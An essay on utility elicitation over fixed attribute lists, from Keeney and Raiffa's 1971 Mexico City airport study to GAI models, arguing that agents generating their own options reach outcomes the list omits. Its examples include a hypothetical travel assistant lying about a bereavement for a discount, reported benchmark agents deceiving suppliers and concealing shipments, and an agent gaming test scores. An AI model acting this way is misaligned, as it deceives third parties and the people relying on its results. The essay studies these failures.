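# Utility elicitation over a fixed list of outcomes, and AI agents that can act outside the list

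## What an elicitation fixes before the first question

Utility elicitation is a family of methods in decision analysis for finding out what a person wants. An analyst asks the person to compare outcomes and fits a utility function to the answers. The function gives each outcome a number, so that the person prefers options with higher expected numbers. The analyst or a computer program can then use the function to rank options that the person has never compared. Analysts have applied these methods to decisions about airport and power plant sites, medical treatment and company strategy, and AI researchers have built them into software that advises people or acts for them.

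Every elicitation starts with an analyst's list of the respects in which outcomes will be compared, and the person answers questions about only those. This does little harm when the person is choosing among a few known options and the analyst wrote the list with those options in mind. But when an agent can act in ways nobody thought of, its actions may lead to outcomes that nobody listed or that the list has no terms for. How useful the elicited utility function is to such an agent depends a good deal on what the analyst fixed before the questions began.

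### Outcomes, gambles and expected utility

The basic step is to describe each outcome as a row of numbers. *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (Raiffa, 1969) describes each alternative by a sequence of scores, one for each attribute, or respect in which the alternative could do well or badly. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) defines an attribute as a measurement scale that shows how far an objective has been achieved. One of Keeney's examples is profit in 1975, in thousands of dollars. A value on the scale, such as 188, is a level. The outcome space is the set of all outcomes that one can describe by picking a level for every attribute.

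Most actions lead to a given outcome only with some probability, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between actions. The standard method is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified this method in the 1940s by showing that if a person's preferences between lotteries obey a few consistency axioms, then some utility function exists whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the person does. One of these axioms is that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

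The axioms guarantee that such a function exists, but someone still has to find it. The classic question for this is the standard gamble, which Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) describe in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*. The elicitor assigns the best outcome in the space a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then offers the person a choice between some outcome x for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The elicitor varies p until the person finds the two equally good. The lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so u(x) = p.

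The numbers 0 and 1 are arbitrary, since stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves every preference unchanged. But the outcomes at the two ends are only the worst and best *in the outcome space*, and the gamble measures every other outcome against them. If something better than the "best" outcome turns up later, no value of p will express how good it is.

### The additive form

Putting a standard gamble to the person for every outcome is hopeless in practice. Ten attributes with five levels each already give 9,765,625 outcomes. Analysts therefore assume that the utility function has some structure, and the most common assumption by far, according to Braziunas and Boutilier, is that it is a sum:

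u(x) = Σ kᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i, vᵢ is a function that runs from 0 at that attribute's worst level to 1 at its best, and kᵢ is a scaling constant, or weight. The weights add up to 1. The person needs to answer only thirty questions, one for each of three intermediate levels on ten attributes, plus enough further questions to fix the ten weights. Each of the thirty can be a small standard gamble on one attribute, with the others held at some default level. An attribute's weight equals the utility of the full outcome in which that attribute is at its best level and all the others are at their worst, so the analyst finds the weight by asking about that outcome.

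People added up scores in this way long before anyone said exactly when it was legitimate. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most procedures for rating people and products relied, often implicitly, on independence between the criteria, and that independence had not been satisfactorily defined. The additive form is correct if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same marginal distribution on each attribute. An attribute's marginal distribution is the set of probabilities of its levels, ignoring the other attributes.

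Suppose a traveller cares about the duration of a journey and the number of stops. One lottery is a coin toss between 5 hours with no stops and 13 hours with two stops. The other is a coin toss between 5 hours with two stops and 13 hours with no stops. In both, the chance of a 5-hour journey is one half, and so is the chance of no stops. An additive utility function has to rate the two lotteries equally, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and each of those depends on one attribute alone. But a real traveller might well prefer the first lottery, because two stops mean rushed connections in a 5-hour journey and leave time for lunch in a 13-hour one.

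A practitioner can often tell from a person's answers that the condition fails. The British government's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the Government Analysis Function, warns analysts not to brush aside a person who answers "it depends". The guide deals mainly with choices that involve no lotteries, but it requires a related kind of independence. Richer forms exist for cases where the condition fails, including a multiplicative form and the generalized additive form, which sums over small groups of attributes instead of single ones. Keeney also thought the simple forms could be good approximations where their assumptions did not hold exactly. That seems right, but how good the approximation is will depend on the outcomes it is later used for.

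### Choices that come before the questions

Keeney divided decision analysis into four steps: structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the decision maker's preferences, and evaluating the alternatives. He called the third step the weakest link, and much of the theory since Fishburn has gone into strengthening it. The problem of unlisted outcomes starts in the first step, which specifies both the attributes and the alternatives.

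An old study of aircraft landings, which Keeney summarises, shows how much researchers settle before they ask the first question. Yntema and Klem wanted to score the safety of landing situations, so they asked twenty US Air Force pilots about three attributes: cloud ceiling from 100 to 5,000 feet, visibility from a quarter of a mile to five miles, and fuel remaining at touchdown from 15 to 250 gallons. They held all other relevant factors at a standard level. Each pilot then chose between the situations in forty pairs, and the researchers judged that these choices matched the pilot's utility function well enough. A fixed list can therefore work, as it did here for experts on a matter of life and death. But the functions did not account for an unusual crosswind or a second aircraft on the runway.

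Besides the attributes, the analyst has to settle their ranges, because a weight measures how much the person cares about the swing from the worst level to the best and has no meaning apart from those two levels. A companion note for British officials, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), uses the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to the family, but if all the cars under review are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it doesn't help them choose. That weight is right for these cars, but it becomes a serious mistake if a much more dangerous one is added to the list, even though the family cares about safety as much as before.

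The analyst next chooses an independence structure, which specifies whether to add utilities for single attributes or for groups of them, or to combine them some other way. The analyst should test this choice with the person, but it also determines which questions the person is asked, and a combination that the structure treats as redundant may never come up.

The options are usually known before the first question too. The Government Analysis Function notes that they are sometimes known before the analysis, sometimes emerge during it, and occasionally become known only after the weights are final, as when a public body publishes its scoring scheme and then invites tenders. In direct rating, a quicker method the guide describes, the best and worst options form the ends of each scale, so nobody can finish the rating until all the options are known.

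*Relational preference rules for control* (2011) notes that value functions cover a fixed set of outcomes, so if the set of variables changes, someone has to elicit a new function. It proposes a language of generic preference rules that carry over when new objects appear. These rules help with more objects of a familiar kind, but it's less obvious that they help with something for which nobody has written a rule.

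### A travel assistant

In an invented example, a software assistant books a trip to a business meeting for a traveller who has answered questions about price, duration and number of stops. Price runs from 0 to 1,000 with a weight of 0.5, duration from 3 to 15 hours with a weight of 0.3, and stops from 0 to 2 with a weight of 0.2. Each term is linear and lower is better, so a price of 600 gets 0.4 of the credit available for price, and a duration of 7 hours gets 8/12 of the credit available for duration.

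| | Price | Duration | Stops | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare of 600, 7 hours, one stop | 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Fare of 300, 5 hours, no stops | 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 | 0.3 × 0.83 = 0.25 | 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.20 | 0.80 |

The assistant gets the cheaper fare by telling the airline, falsely, that the traveller is flying to a relative's funeral and qualifies for a bereavement discount. The lie doesn't lower the ticket's score, because honesty is not one of the attributes. A ticket bought honestly with the same price, duration and stops would also score 0.80. The traveller may or may not be glad to pay 300 more to avoid lying about a death in the family. The elicitation didn't include a question about this, so it could have missed the preference even if the traveller answered every question accurately.

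If the analyst prepared the list for comparing tickets on an ordinary booking site, where every fare is open to anyone who pays it, leaving out honesty was correct. Honesty has no swing between the best and worst options on such a site, so by the logic of the car example its proper weight is zero. The omission became an error when the assistant started producing options of its own.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar set-up to study language models that recommend flights to a simulated user. Four numbers describe each flight: departure time, duration, stops and price. The user has a fixed weight for each, drawn from five possible values, and always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees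 which one the user wanted. A model trained on the recommendations of an ideal statistical reasoner agreed with that reasoner 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the user's true choices and one third for guessing. This is a clean way to study learning from choices, partly because the user cares only about the four numbers and the model can only pick from the three flights.

### Four kinds of unlisted outcome

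Outside such a simulation, an outcome can escape the elicitation in four ways, and each one causes a different problem for the score.

Suppose a flight is overbooked, and the airline pays the traveller 200 to take a worse one, with 15 hours of travel and two stops. The price is then −200, which is outside the elicited range. If the assistant extends the straight line, the price term is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60, and the journey beats the ordinary ticket at 0.50 despite having the worst listed duration and the most stops. If the assistant caps the term at its old maximum, the two tie. If it discards anything out of range, it never considers the offer. The traveller's answers give no reason to prefer one of these treatments. The Government Analysis Function lets practitioners extend a scale below 0 or above 100 so that they don't automatically discard unforeseen options. This is sensible, but the shape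 of the extension is a guess until someone asks the traveller. The analyst can do this easily here, by running a new gamble with the payment as the top prize and measuring how far above the old best outcome it lies.

A fare of 600 buys a 5-hour journey with two stops. All three levels are in range, and the traveller has answered questions about each of them, but always with the other attributes at their default levels, so this combination was never checked. The additive form gives it 0.20 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.45, only just below the ordinary ticket. That may be far too high for a traveller who dreads missing a connection. The score depends entirely on the independence condition, which questions like the coin tosses described earlier would have tested.

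The false bereavement claim involves an attribute that isn't on the list. The outcome can still be described using the listed attributes, with every value in range, and its score looks as trustworthy as any other. This is harder to catch than a price of −200, which a program can flag, because two outcomes that differ in something the traveller cares about have the same row of numbers, and nobody can tell from the row that anything is missing.

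Some outcomes can't be described by the attributes. Suppose the assistant persuades the client to hold the meeting by video call. There is no journey, so "stops" has no value, not even the zero it would have for a direct flight. A program that enters 0 for price, duration and stops anyway will compute 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.2 = 1.075, better than the best possible trip. A program that keeps the price of 0 but treats the other two entries as missing, and gives them no credit, will compute 0.50. Neither figure reflects what the traveller wants. Adding an attribute would let the score account for the lie about the funeral, but here the existing attributes no longer apply, because they compare trips and assume the traveller will make one. Whether a video call is a good substitute depends on what the meeting was for.

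The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. For instance, if we say the video call has a duration of zero hours, it also has a level outside the range. The distinction is still useful because the cases need different repairs: a new gamble, a test of independence, another attribute or a fresh description of the problem.

### Menus and inventions

These problems rarely arise when someone chooses from a fixed menu. The analyst knows the options before designing the scoring, and can therefore set ranges that cover them all, look for differences that the attributes miss, and check unusual combinations. Whoever compiled the menu has usually also removed any options that involve fraud.

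An agent that invents its own options loses that protection, and its actions can affect more of the world. In most cases, I think the more important reason is a selection effect: an agent searching for a high score tends to find the outcomes that the score overrates. The assistant favors the bereavement fare because the fare's main drawback doesn't lower its score. The assistant may contain plenty of information about why lying is wrong, but that information has no effect if the assistant ranks options by the score alone.

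AI agents already work in this open-ended way. Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own ventures, such as a firm called Same Day Funeral Programs, and compete for real profit. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Nobody elicited that objective from a person, so the benchmark does not test elicitation, but it does show what agents do when scored on a single attribute. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments under a written policy. GPT-6 Sol, which earned the most with an average balance of $14,428, kept goods it had not paid for.

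An agent can act outside the list without cheating. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a test in which a model plays an airline's service agent and a distressed customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline's rules forbid changes to such bookings, and the test's designers expected the model to refuse. The model noticed that the rules allowed a change of cabin, and that bookings in a higher cabin could be changed, so it proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights. This would cost the customer more, but it was within the rules. The designers had not anticipated this solution, and the test recorded it as a failure.

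## The Mexico City airport study of 1971

Decision analysts developed their methods for slower work, where a few experts study one decision for weeks and officials read the result before anyone acts. One of their early large projects was a study of Mexico City's airports in the summer of 1971. The city's airport was running out of room on a difficult site. Rojas Guzman (1995) explains in *Priorities for the Mexico City International Airport Under Privatization* that the runways lie on a former lake bed and sink at different rates, so half the airport closes whenever workers level them. The surrounding mountains leave aircraft few safe ways in and out.

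The Ministry of Public Works had already proposed a new airport near Zumpango, about 40 kilometres to the north, while the Ministry of Communications and Transport had proposed expanding the old one. Both had something to gain. Domínguez Virgen, in *Windows of Opportunity and Public Policy Coalitions*, points out that Public Works would have led the construction at Zumpango, while Communications ran the existing facilities. Some former officials also remember the public works minister as a possible next president, and a new airport would have been a triumph for him.

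The study was for the Ministry of Public Works. According to Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Airport Development for Mexico City*, two ministry officials directed it, with Keeney, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville of MIT as consultants. The consultants spent a total of 50 man-days on it.

Their first model compared strategies that assigned types of aircraft, such as domestic, international and military, to airports in the area. Keeney's *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (1973) lists the six attributes: cost, capacity, safety, access time, social disruption and noise. The team adapted them to cover effects over time, since the airports had to serve the city for the rest of the century. It also estimated how likely the various levels were and elicited a utility function over the six attributes from Mexico's Director of Airports.

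### From independence checks to a utility function

The analyst checks for two kinds of independence before building a utility function over six attributes from answers about one or two attributes at a time.

Two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if the person's trade-off between them does not depend on the levels of the others. To test this, the analyst might ask how much extra cost the Director would accept to cut ten minutes from the journey to the airport, first for a quiet airport and then for a noisy one. If the answer changes, cost and access time are not preferentially independent of the rest.

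An attribute is utility independent of the others if a person's choices between gambles on it stay the same whatever the levels of the others. Suppose the Director prefers a guaranteed 45-minute journey to an even chance of 20 or 80 minutes. If journey time is utility independent, the Director will still prefer it when the airport costs twice as much or handles fewer flights.

Keeney's 1975 survey states a theorem for three or more attributes that needs surprisingly few of these checks. It's enough to find one attribute that is utility independent of all the others and that forms a preferentially independent pair with each of them. With six attributes, this means checking five pairs and one set of gambles. The utility function must then be either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is

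1 + k u(x) = (1 + k k₁ v₁(x₁)) × (1 + k k₂ v₂(x₂)) × … × (1 + k kₙ vₙ(xₙ)).

The functions vᵢ and the scaling constants kᵢ mean the same as in the additive form. The additive form is correct if the scaling constants add up to 1, and the multiplicative form if they don't. The analyst can calculate the extra constant k without asking another question. At the best outcome u and every vᵢ equal 1, so k must satisfy 1 + k = (1 + k k₁) × … × (1 + k kₙ). The value of k is between −1 and 0 if the scaling constants add up to more than 1, and above 0 if they add up to less.

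The analyst therefore has to find a one-attribute function and a scaling constant for each of the six attributes. *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Sicherman, 1975) describes two kinds of question for finding the constants. One is the standard gamble, for instance on an airport with the best access time and the worst level of every other attribute.

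This is an odd thing to ask anyone to imagine, and Keeney and Sicherman list the need for such extreme questions as a shortcoming of existing practice. Their other, less extreme question asks for a level of one attribute and a level of another that the person finds equally good, each with the other attribute at its worst. The answer gives kᵢvᵢ = kⱼvⱼ, and so the ratio of the two constants. Five such questions and one gamble are enough for six attributes.

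These forms can sometimes still be used when preferences fail the checks. Keeney and Sicherman suggest putting one utility function inside another, which gives the analyst an extra constant and lets the trade-off between two attributes depend on a third. They also note that a ranking may depend much more on the scaling constants than on small changes in the shape of the one-attribute functions.

### An example with two attributes

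When there are only two attributes, the theorem requires each to be utility independent of the other. The multiplicative form then reduces to an expression that also appears in Abbas (2010), *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*:

u = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)v₁v₂.

In an invented example, an official cares only about access time and noise. The official finds an airport with the best access time and the worst noise as good as a 0.4 chance of the best airport, so k₁ = 0.4. A similar question about noise gives k₂ = 0.3. These constants add up to 0.7 rather than 1, so the additive form is wrong and the last term has a coefficient of 0.3. Therefore k = 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3) = 2.5, which satisfies the equation for k because 1 + 2.5 = (1 + 1) × (1 + 0.75).

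Of the two sites, the near one is quick to reach but noisy, and the far one is slower to reach but fairly quiet. The last column shows the result of assuming the additive form and rescaling the constants to 4/7 and 3/7 so that they add up to 1.

| | Access time (v₁) | Noise (v₂) | Multiplicative utility | Additive, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near site | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.36 + 0.06 + 0.054 = 0.474 | 0.600 |
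| Far site | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.20 + 0.21 + 0.105 = 0.515 | 0.586 |

The near site has the higher utility under the additive form, and the far site does under the multiplicative form. The official might have a good reason for these answers. Noise could lead the neighbours to demand a night curfew, and a quick journey to the airport is worth less if there are no flights for part of the day.

The same preference shows up in coin tosses like the traveller's. A toss between the best access time and noise and the worst of both has an expected utility of 0.5. A toss between the best access time with the worst noise and the worst access time with the best noise has an expected utility of only (0.4 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.35. An additive function would have to rate the two gambles equally.

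All of these checks concern the listed attributes, over the ranges the analyst chose. A trade-off can be steady within a range and change completely outside it. Abbas gives the example of wealth and the air we breathe, where the amount of money that would make up for losing some air depends on how much is left. Air is plentiful in ordinary decisions, so a check of that trade-off would rarely reveal a problem. For preferences that vary in this way, Keeney uses different utility functions for separate regions of the outcome space, but the analyst has to know that those regions exist.

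The checks also don't show whether the right person is answering. The function for Mexico contained the Director's view of how bad social disruption is, and the people whose lives the airport would disrupt may have disagreed. Some analysts of the period sought a wider range of views. In a study of treatments for cleft lip and palate that Keeney summarises, Krischer questioned 89 clinicians and 30 parents and found little difference in their preferences. Gros, who studied sites for nuclear plants on the New England coast, assessed separate functions for environmentalists, power companies, regulators and local groups, though the answers came from individuals who knew each group's interests.

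### The second model

The six attributes suit the question of which aircraft should use which airport, but they leave out much of what a government cares about when two of its ministries disagree and it has to commit money for decades. The team then built a second model, about how the government should proceed with the project. According to Keeney, it explicitly included less tangible factors, such as political effects, prestige, flexibility to adapt the policy later, and overall effectiveness. In his 1973 paper, effectiveness covers the six original attributes, so the second model probably included the first as one consideration among several.

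Keeney doesn't say what prompted the second model, so it isn't clear whether someone in the ministry objected to the first ranking. But the team had time to add to the list because the first model only produced advice, which people could examine before acting. If a program had started construction as soon as it found the highest score, it would have acted on the six attributes alone, and the government would have discovered any missing consideration after paying for the runways.

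The advice was cautious. In Rojas Guzman's account, the study suggested buying land for the Zumpango airport, building one major runway and a modest terminal, and waiting five years before deciding in more detail what to do next. Borins, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on airport planning in Toronto, remembers Raiffa advising the government to upgrade the existing airport before making a huge and irrevocable commitment to Zumpango. The accounts differ on where the government should spend first, but in both it postpones the largest decision.

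This fits a model that gives credit for flexibility. Flexibility is an unusual attribute because it also helps a strategy cope with considerations that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who suspects that the list is incomplete therefore has a reason to give flexibility a high weight, even without knowing what is missing.

Keeney writes that the work had a major impact on the ministry's recommendations to the president, but that its effect on the final decision was unclear. Because he was one of the analysts, his doubt about the final decision is perhaps more persuasive than his claim of a major impact. President Luis Echeverría postponed the Zumpango project in the last days of his term in 1976. Domínguez Virgen attributes this to a later study by independent consultants, who favoured small investments in the old airport while the government acquired land for a new one. An economic crisis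 then made the plan a lower priority, and informal settlements spread over the land.

Two later airport projects were cancelled. In 2001 Vicente Fox's government chose a site at Texcoco and Atenco, where it needed to expropriate 5,391 hectares of communally held farmland. It gave up in August 2002, after negotiations failed and protests broke out, some of them violent. During fieldwork in 2003 and 2005, Domínguez Virgen asked officials which criteria they had used to evaluate the project. They emphasized technical matters much more than social and political obstacles, and hardly mentioned the people it would have displaced, even though the dispute over the land had already ended the project. The analysts of 1971 had put social disruption on their list thirty years before the Texcoco project.

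The other project was a 13-billion-dollar airport that the government began in September 2014 and terminated in December 2018, during construction. Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli (2021), in *What does it take to kill a megaproject?*, attribute the termination to a political decision in a polarised country. Neither was the project that Keeney and his colleagues studied, so the two cancellations don't refute the 1971 analysis.

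### Why a short list can be enough

Decision analysts can justify using just six attributes for an airport because the list only has to cover what differs between the options. This extends the reasoning about the family's equally safe cars.

Suppose every strategy under review would have the same effect on Mexico's foreign relations. In the additive form, foreign relations would add the same amount to every score, so the ranking wouldn't change. In the multiplicative form, they would contribute the same factor, 1 + k kᵢ vᵢ, to every product. This factor is always positive, because k is greater than −1 and neither kᵢ nor vᵢ exceeds 1, so the ranking again stays the same. The analyst can therefore leave foreign relations out and ask the Director fewer questions.

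The argument relies on independence as well as on equal levels. If an omitted attribute affects the trade-offs between the listed ones, it also has to stay at the level the person had in mind when answering. In Yntema and Klem's landing study, a pilot who would accept a low ceiling in light wind might refuse it in a strong crosswind, even if the crosswind is the same on both runways. The forty test pairs were a fair test of how well the function combined the three listed attributes, but they couldn't detect this effect because they varied only those three.

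*Telling a Computer how to Evaluate Multidimensional Situations*, a 1965 paper by Yntema and Klem, also shows how quickly the work grows with the number of attributes. It used a more general form than the multiplicative one, with three one-attribute functions and eight scaling constants, one for each combination of best and worst levels. The scale fixes two of the eight at 0 and 1. Six attributes would have 64 combinations. The simpler forms avoid this exponential growth, but every new attribute still needs its own function, its own constant and more independence checks.

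Analysts usually want a set of attributes to be complete, usable in practice, easy to divide into parts that the person can consider separately, free of double counting, and small. Completeness and small size conflict, but the point about known options makes a compromise possible. Avoiding double counting also helps. Abbas describes a house buyer who cares about the total cost but not how much of it is maintenance, so maintenance doesn't need a separate place on the list. It would need one if the buyer would take pride in a house with low maintenance costs and enjoy telling friends about it.

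Each attribute also has to measure the right thing. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, complain that people typically give this too little thought. They say an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Direct measures are often hard to get. One attribute in Gros's nuclear study was the temperature of the cooling water a plant releases, presumably as a stand-in for damage to the coast. This is reasonable for comparing similar plants, but it would not reflect the harm done by a plant that released cool water and poisoned the fish.

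A very short list can still be adequate. In his doctoral work, Keeney assessed the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. He used two attributes: the percentage of requested blood that the hospital didn't have, and the percentage of blood that passed its legal lifetime unused. The nurse's answers satisfied utility independence, and Keeney thought the resulting function represented those preferences reasonably well. The options were inventory policies, which could go wrong mostly by leaving the hospital with too little blood or too much.

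### When the options are not known in advance

Defending a short list of outcomes requires someone who can check that the options don't differ in any important way that the list omits. This is easy with five options, and it can also be done when there are too many to inspect one by one. With three types of aircraft and two airports, there are eight ways to assign the types to the airports. If the government can change the assignment at three dates, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 strategies. Nobody needs to study all 512, because they all consist of the same few moves, and an analyst can think through what those moves might affect.

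It's much harder if a planner can propose anything. Borins attributes much of the later growth in the capacity of existing airports to measures such as better avionics and peak-load pricing, or charging more at busy times. If a planning program with the Director's utility function came up with peak-load pricing, the proposal would probably get a very high score, because it would add usable capacity with hardly any construction and without displacing anyone. It might deserve that score, but higher charges might also push flights from poorer regions out of the morning, and none of the six attributes covers this if "cost" means what the government spends.

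The resulting error is easy to calculate if the missing numbers are known. Suppose fairness between regions should have an additive weight of 0.2, leaving 0.8 for the six listed attributes together. Peak-load pricing beats the best conventional strategy by 0.10 on the listed attributes, which adds 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 to its overall utility. It also lowers fairness from 0.9 to 0.4 on its own scale, which subtracts 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The conventional strategy is therefore better by 0.02, although the program scores it 0.10 lower.

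New options can also make an attribute on the list a poor measure. Keeney describes a study by Roche of how a small school district should divide money between English, science, mathematics and social studies. Roche and the school staff measured each programme by the percentage of students at or above grade level on standardised tests, and nine officials gave their preferences. This measure seems sensible for dividing a budget, but an agent that could also decide how to teach might raise the percentage by drilling the students just below grade level and neglecting everyone else.

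Adding attributes until the list covers whatever an agent might do gives up the advantage of a short list. It also requires people to foresee a great deal, and MBA students in one set of experiments left out half of their objectives even for a decision of their own. Sensitivity analysis is a good way to find out whether a doubtful weight matters, but it can't test a criterion that nobody thought of including. *Building Consensus in Environmental Impact Assessment Through Multicriteria Modeling and Sensitivity Analysis*, for example, compares two sites for Mexico City's new airport and tests whether the ranking would change with different weights, different scores or a different arrangement of the criteria.

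Another response is to limit the agent to actions the analyst has thought through. A planner that can only assign aircraft to airports is fairly safe with the six attributes, but it can't propose peak-load pricing. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how valuable the agent's new ideas would be and how bad the worst of them could be.

The Mexican team could do without either because it could go back to its clients. Keeney lists the generation of creative alternatives among the benefits of asking people about their preferences. A new alternative gives the analyst a reason to review the list and, if necessary, ask more questions. This is manageable when a committee thinks of a few new strategies in a summer. An agent that produces a thousand in an afternoon would need some way to tell which ones require another question, and the Director would have to be willing to answer.

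## Software that elicits preferences over 26 variables

People will answer only a limited number of questions about their preferences, so computer scientists have looked for ways to elicit utilities with fewer. One way is to choose a form of utility function that lets attributes interact but needs few numbers to specify. Another is to skip questions whose answers wouldn't change the decision. In 2005, Braziunas and Boutilier, then at the University of Toronto, combined the two and tested the result on the choice of a rental car described by 26 variables.

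### Groups that share an attribute

The additive form gives every attribute its own term and so leaves no room for interactions. The generalized additive form, or GAI for short, gives each term a small group of attributes, and an attribute can belong to several groups. Fishburn introduced the form in 1967. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, a conference paper of 1995 that went online much later, gave it its present name. With three attributes it might look like this:

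u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃)

Suppose a traveller cares about a trip's duration (x₁), stops (x₂) and luggage (x₃). As before, stops are worse in a short journey. They are also worse with suitcases, which airlines can lose. But the amount of luggage doesn't affect how much the traveller minds a longer journey. One term can then cover duration and stops, and the other can cover stops and luggage. If each attribute has four levels, there are 64 outcomes, but each term is a table of only 16 entries, so 32 numbers are enough. Ten such attributes linked in a chain would need nine tables, with 144 entries in total, to cover 1,048,576 outcomes.

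Fishburn also showed that the form can be used exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same marginal distribution on each group of attributes. Suppose a traveller compares two coin tosses between trips that all have one stop. One toss gives either 5 hours with a cabin bag or 13 hours with two suitcases. The other gives either 5 hours with two suitcases or 13 hours with a cabin bag. Both tosses give the same probabilities to every combination of duration and stops, and to every combination of stops and luggage, so the traveller must find them equally good. The traveller can still care how durations are paired with stops, which the additive form would not allow.

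### Value that moves between tables

A single term of an additive function can be interpreted on its own. If the term for duration is higher at 5 hours than at 7, the traveller prefers the 5-hour journey, all else being equal. Braziunas and Boutilier show with a small example that a GAI table can't be read this way.

In the travel case, suppose the duration-and-stops table gives 10 to a direct 5-hour journey and 5 to a 5-hour journey with one stop. If we subtract 5 from every entry for a direct journey in that table, add 5 to every entry for a journey with one stop, and make the opposite changes in the stops-and-luggage table, these two values swap but every trip keeps the same total. The stops-and-luggage entries below are invented.

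| 5-hour trip with a cabin bag | Duration and stops | Stops and luggage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before the change | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| One stop, before the change | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Direct, after the change | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| One stop, after the change | 10 | −3 | 7 |

The traveller still prefers the direct trip after the change, even though the duration-and-stops table now seems to favour the stop. Value can move between the tables through the attribute they share, so infinitely many pairs of tables represent the same preferences. If an elicitor asks the traveller for the number that belongs in one cell, there is no single correct answer. Braziunas and Boutilier say that the procedures of the time often ignored this problem, and they cite one of Boutilier's own as an example.

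### Questions with a fixed meaning

Their repair starts with a default outcome, which is any outcome the elicitor likes to use as a reference. Fishburn proved that under his condition the utility of every outcome follows from the utilities of outcomes in which some attributes are at their default levels. In the travel case,

u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u(x₁, x₂, x₃⁰) + u(x₁⁰, x₂, x₃) − u(x₁⁰, x₂, x₃⁰),

where x₁⁰ is the default duration and x₃⁰ the default luggage. The subtraction is there because the first two items both include the value of the stops. Each of the three items is the utility of a complete trip, so a standard gamble can measure it.

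This also determines the numbers in the tables. The duration-and-stops table holds u(x₁, x₂, x₃⁰), and the stops-and-luggage table holds the rest. If the default luggage is a cabin bag, the duration-and-stops table must have 13 and 7 for the two 5-hour trips, and the stops-and-luggage table must have 0 for a cabin bag whatever the number of stops.

In *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, Gonzales and Perny (2004) built a questionnaire from lotteries over complete outcomes. This is sound in theory, but a complete description of a rental car has 26 variables, and Braziunas and Boutilier doubted that anyone could compare outcomes with more than a few variables. They wanted questions that mention only a few attributes and still have a definite meaning.

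They used conditioning sets. A group's conditioning set contains every attribute outside the group that shares a term with an attribute inside it. In one example, seven attributes form five groups: {1, 2, 3, 6}, {1, 2, 7}, {2, 4}, {4, 5} and {5, 6}. Attribute 4 shares a term with attribute 2, and attribute 5 shares one with attribute 6, so the conditioning set of {4, 5} is {2, 6}.

Once attributes 2 and 6 are at their default levels, attributes 1, 3 and 7 cannot affect how the person chooses between gambles on attributes 4 and 5. This is because every term that contains attribute 4 or 5 can otherwise contain only attributes 2 and 6, which are fixed. The other terms add the same amount to both gambles, so they cancel. The elicitor can therefore ask about only four of the seven attributes.

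The question is a small standard gamble. The person compares a certain combination of levels for the group with a lottery between the group's best and worst combinations, called its anchors. Everything outside the group stays at its default level. The combination's local value is the probability p of getting the best anchor that makes the person indifferent between the two options.

Each group's local values run from 0 to 1 regardless of how much the group matters, so values from different groups are not yet comparable. To put them on a common scale, the elicitor asks about each group's anchors as complete outcomes, with all other attributes at their defaults. This takes two questions per group, or one if the default outcome is also the worst outcome.

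Suppose the traveller's duration-and-stops anchors have utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and a 9-hour journey with one stop has a local value of 0.5. With the default cabin bag, this trip has a utility of 0.2 + (0.9 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.55. The stops-and-luggage anchors have utilities of 0.8 and 0.3, and with one stop, the local value is 0.7 for a cabin bag and 0.4 for two suitcases. Swapping the cabin bag for two suitcases changes the trip's utility by (0.8 − 0.3) × (0.4 − 0.7) = −0.15, to 0.40.

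### Choosing the next question

The software can recommend a good car before the customer has answered every such question. Braziunas and Boutilier's program started with a probability distribution for each unknown local value. It then asked yes-or-no questions, choosing each one by its expected value of information. For example, it asked whether the customer would prefer a particular combination to a lottery with a given p.

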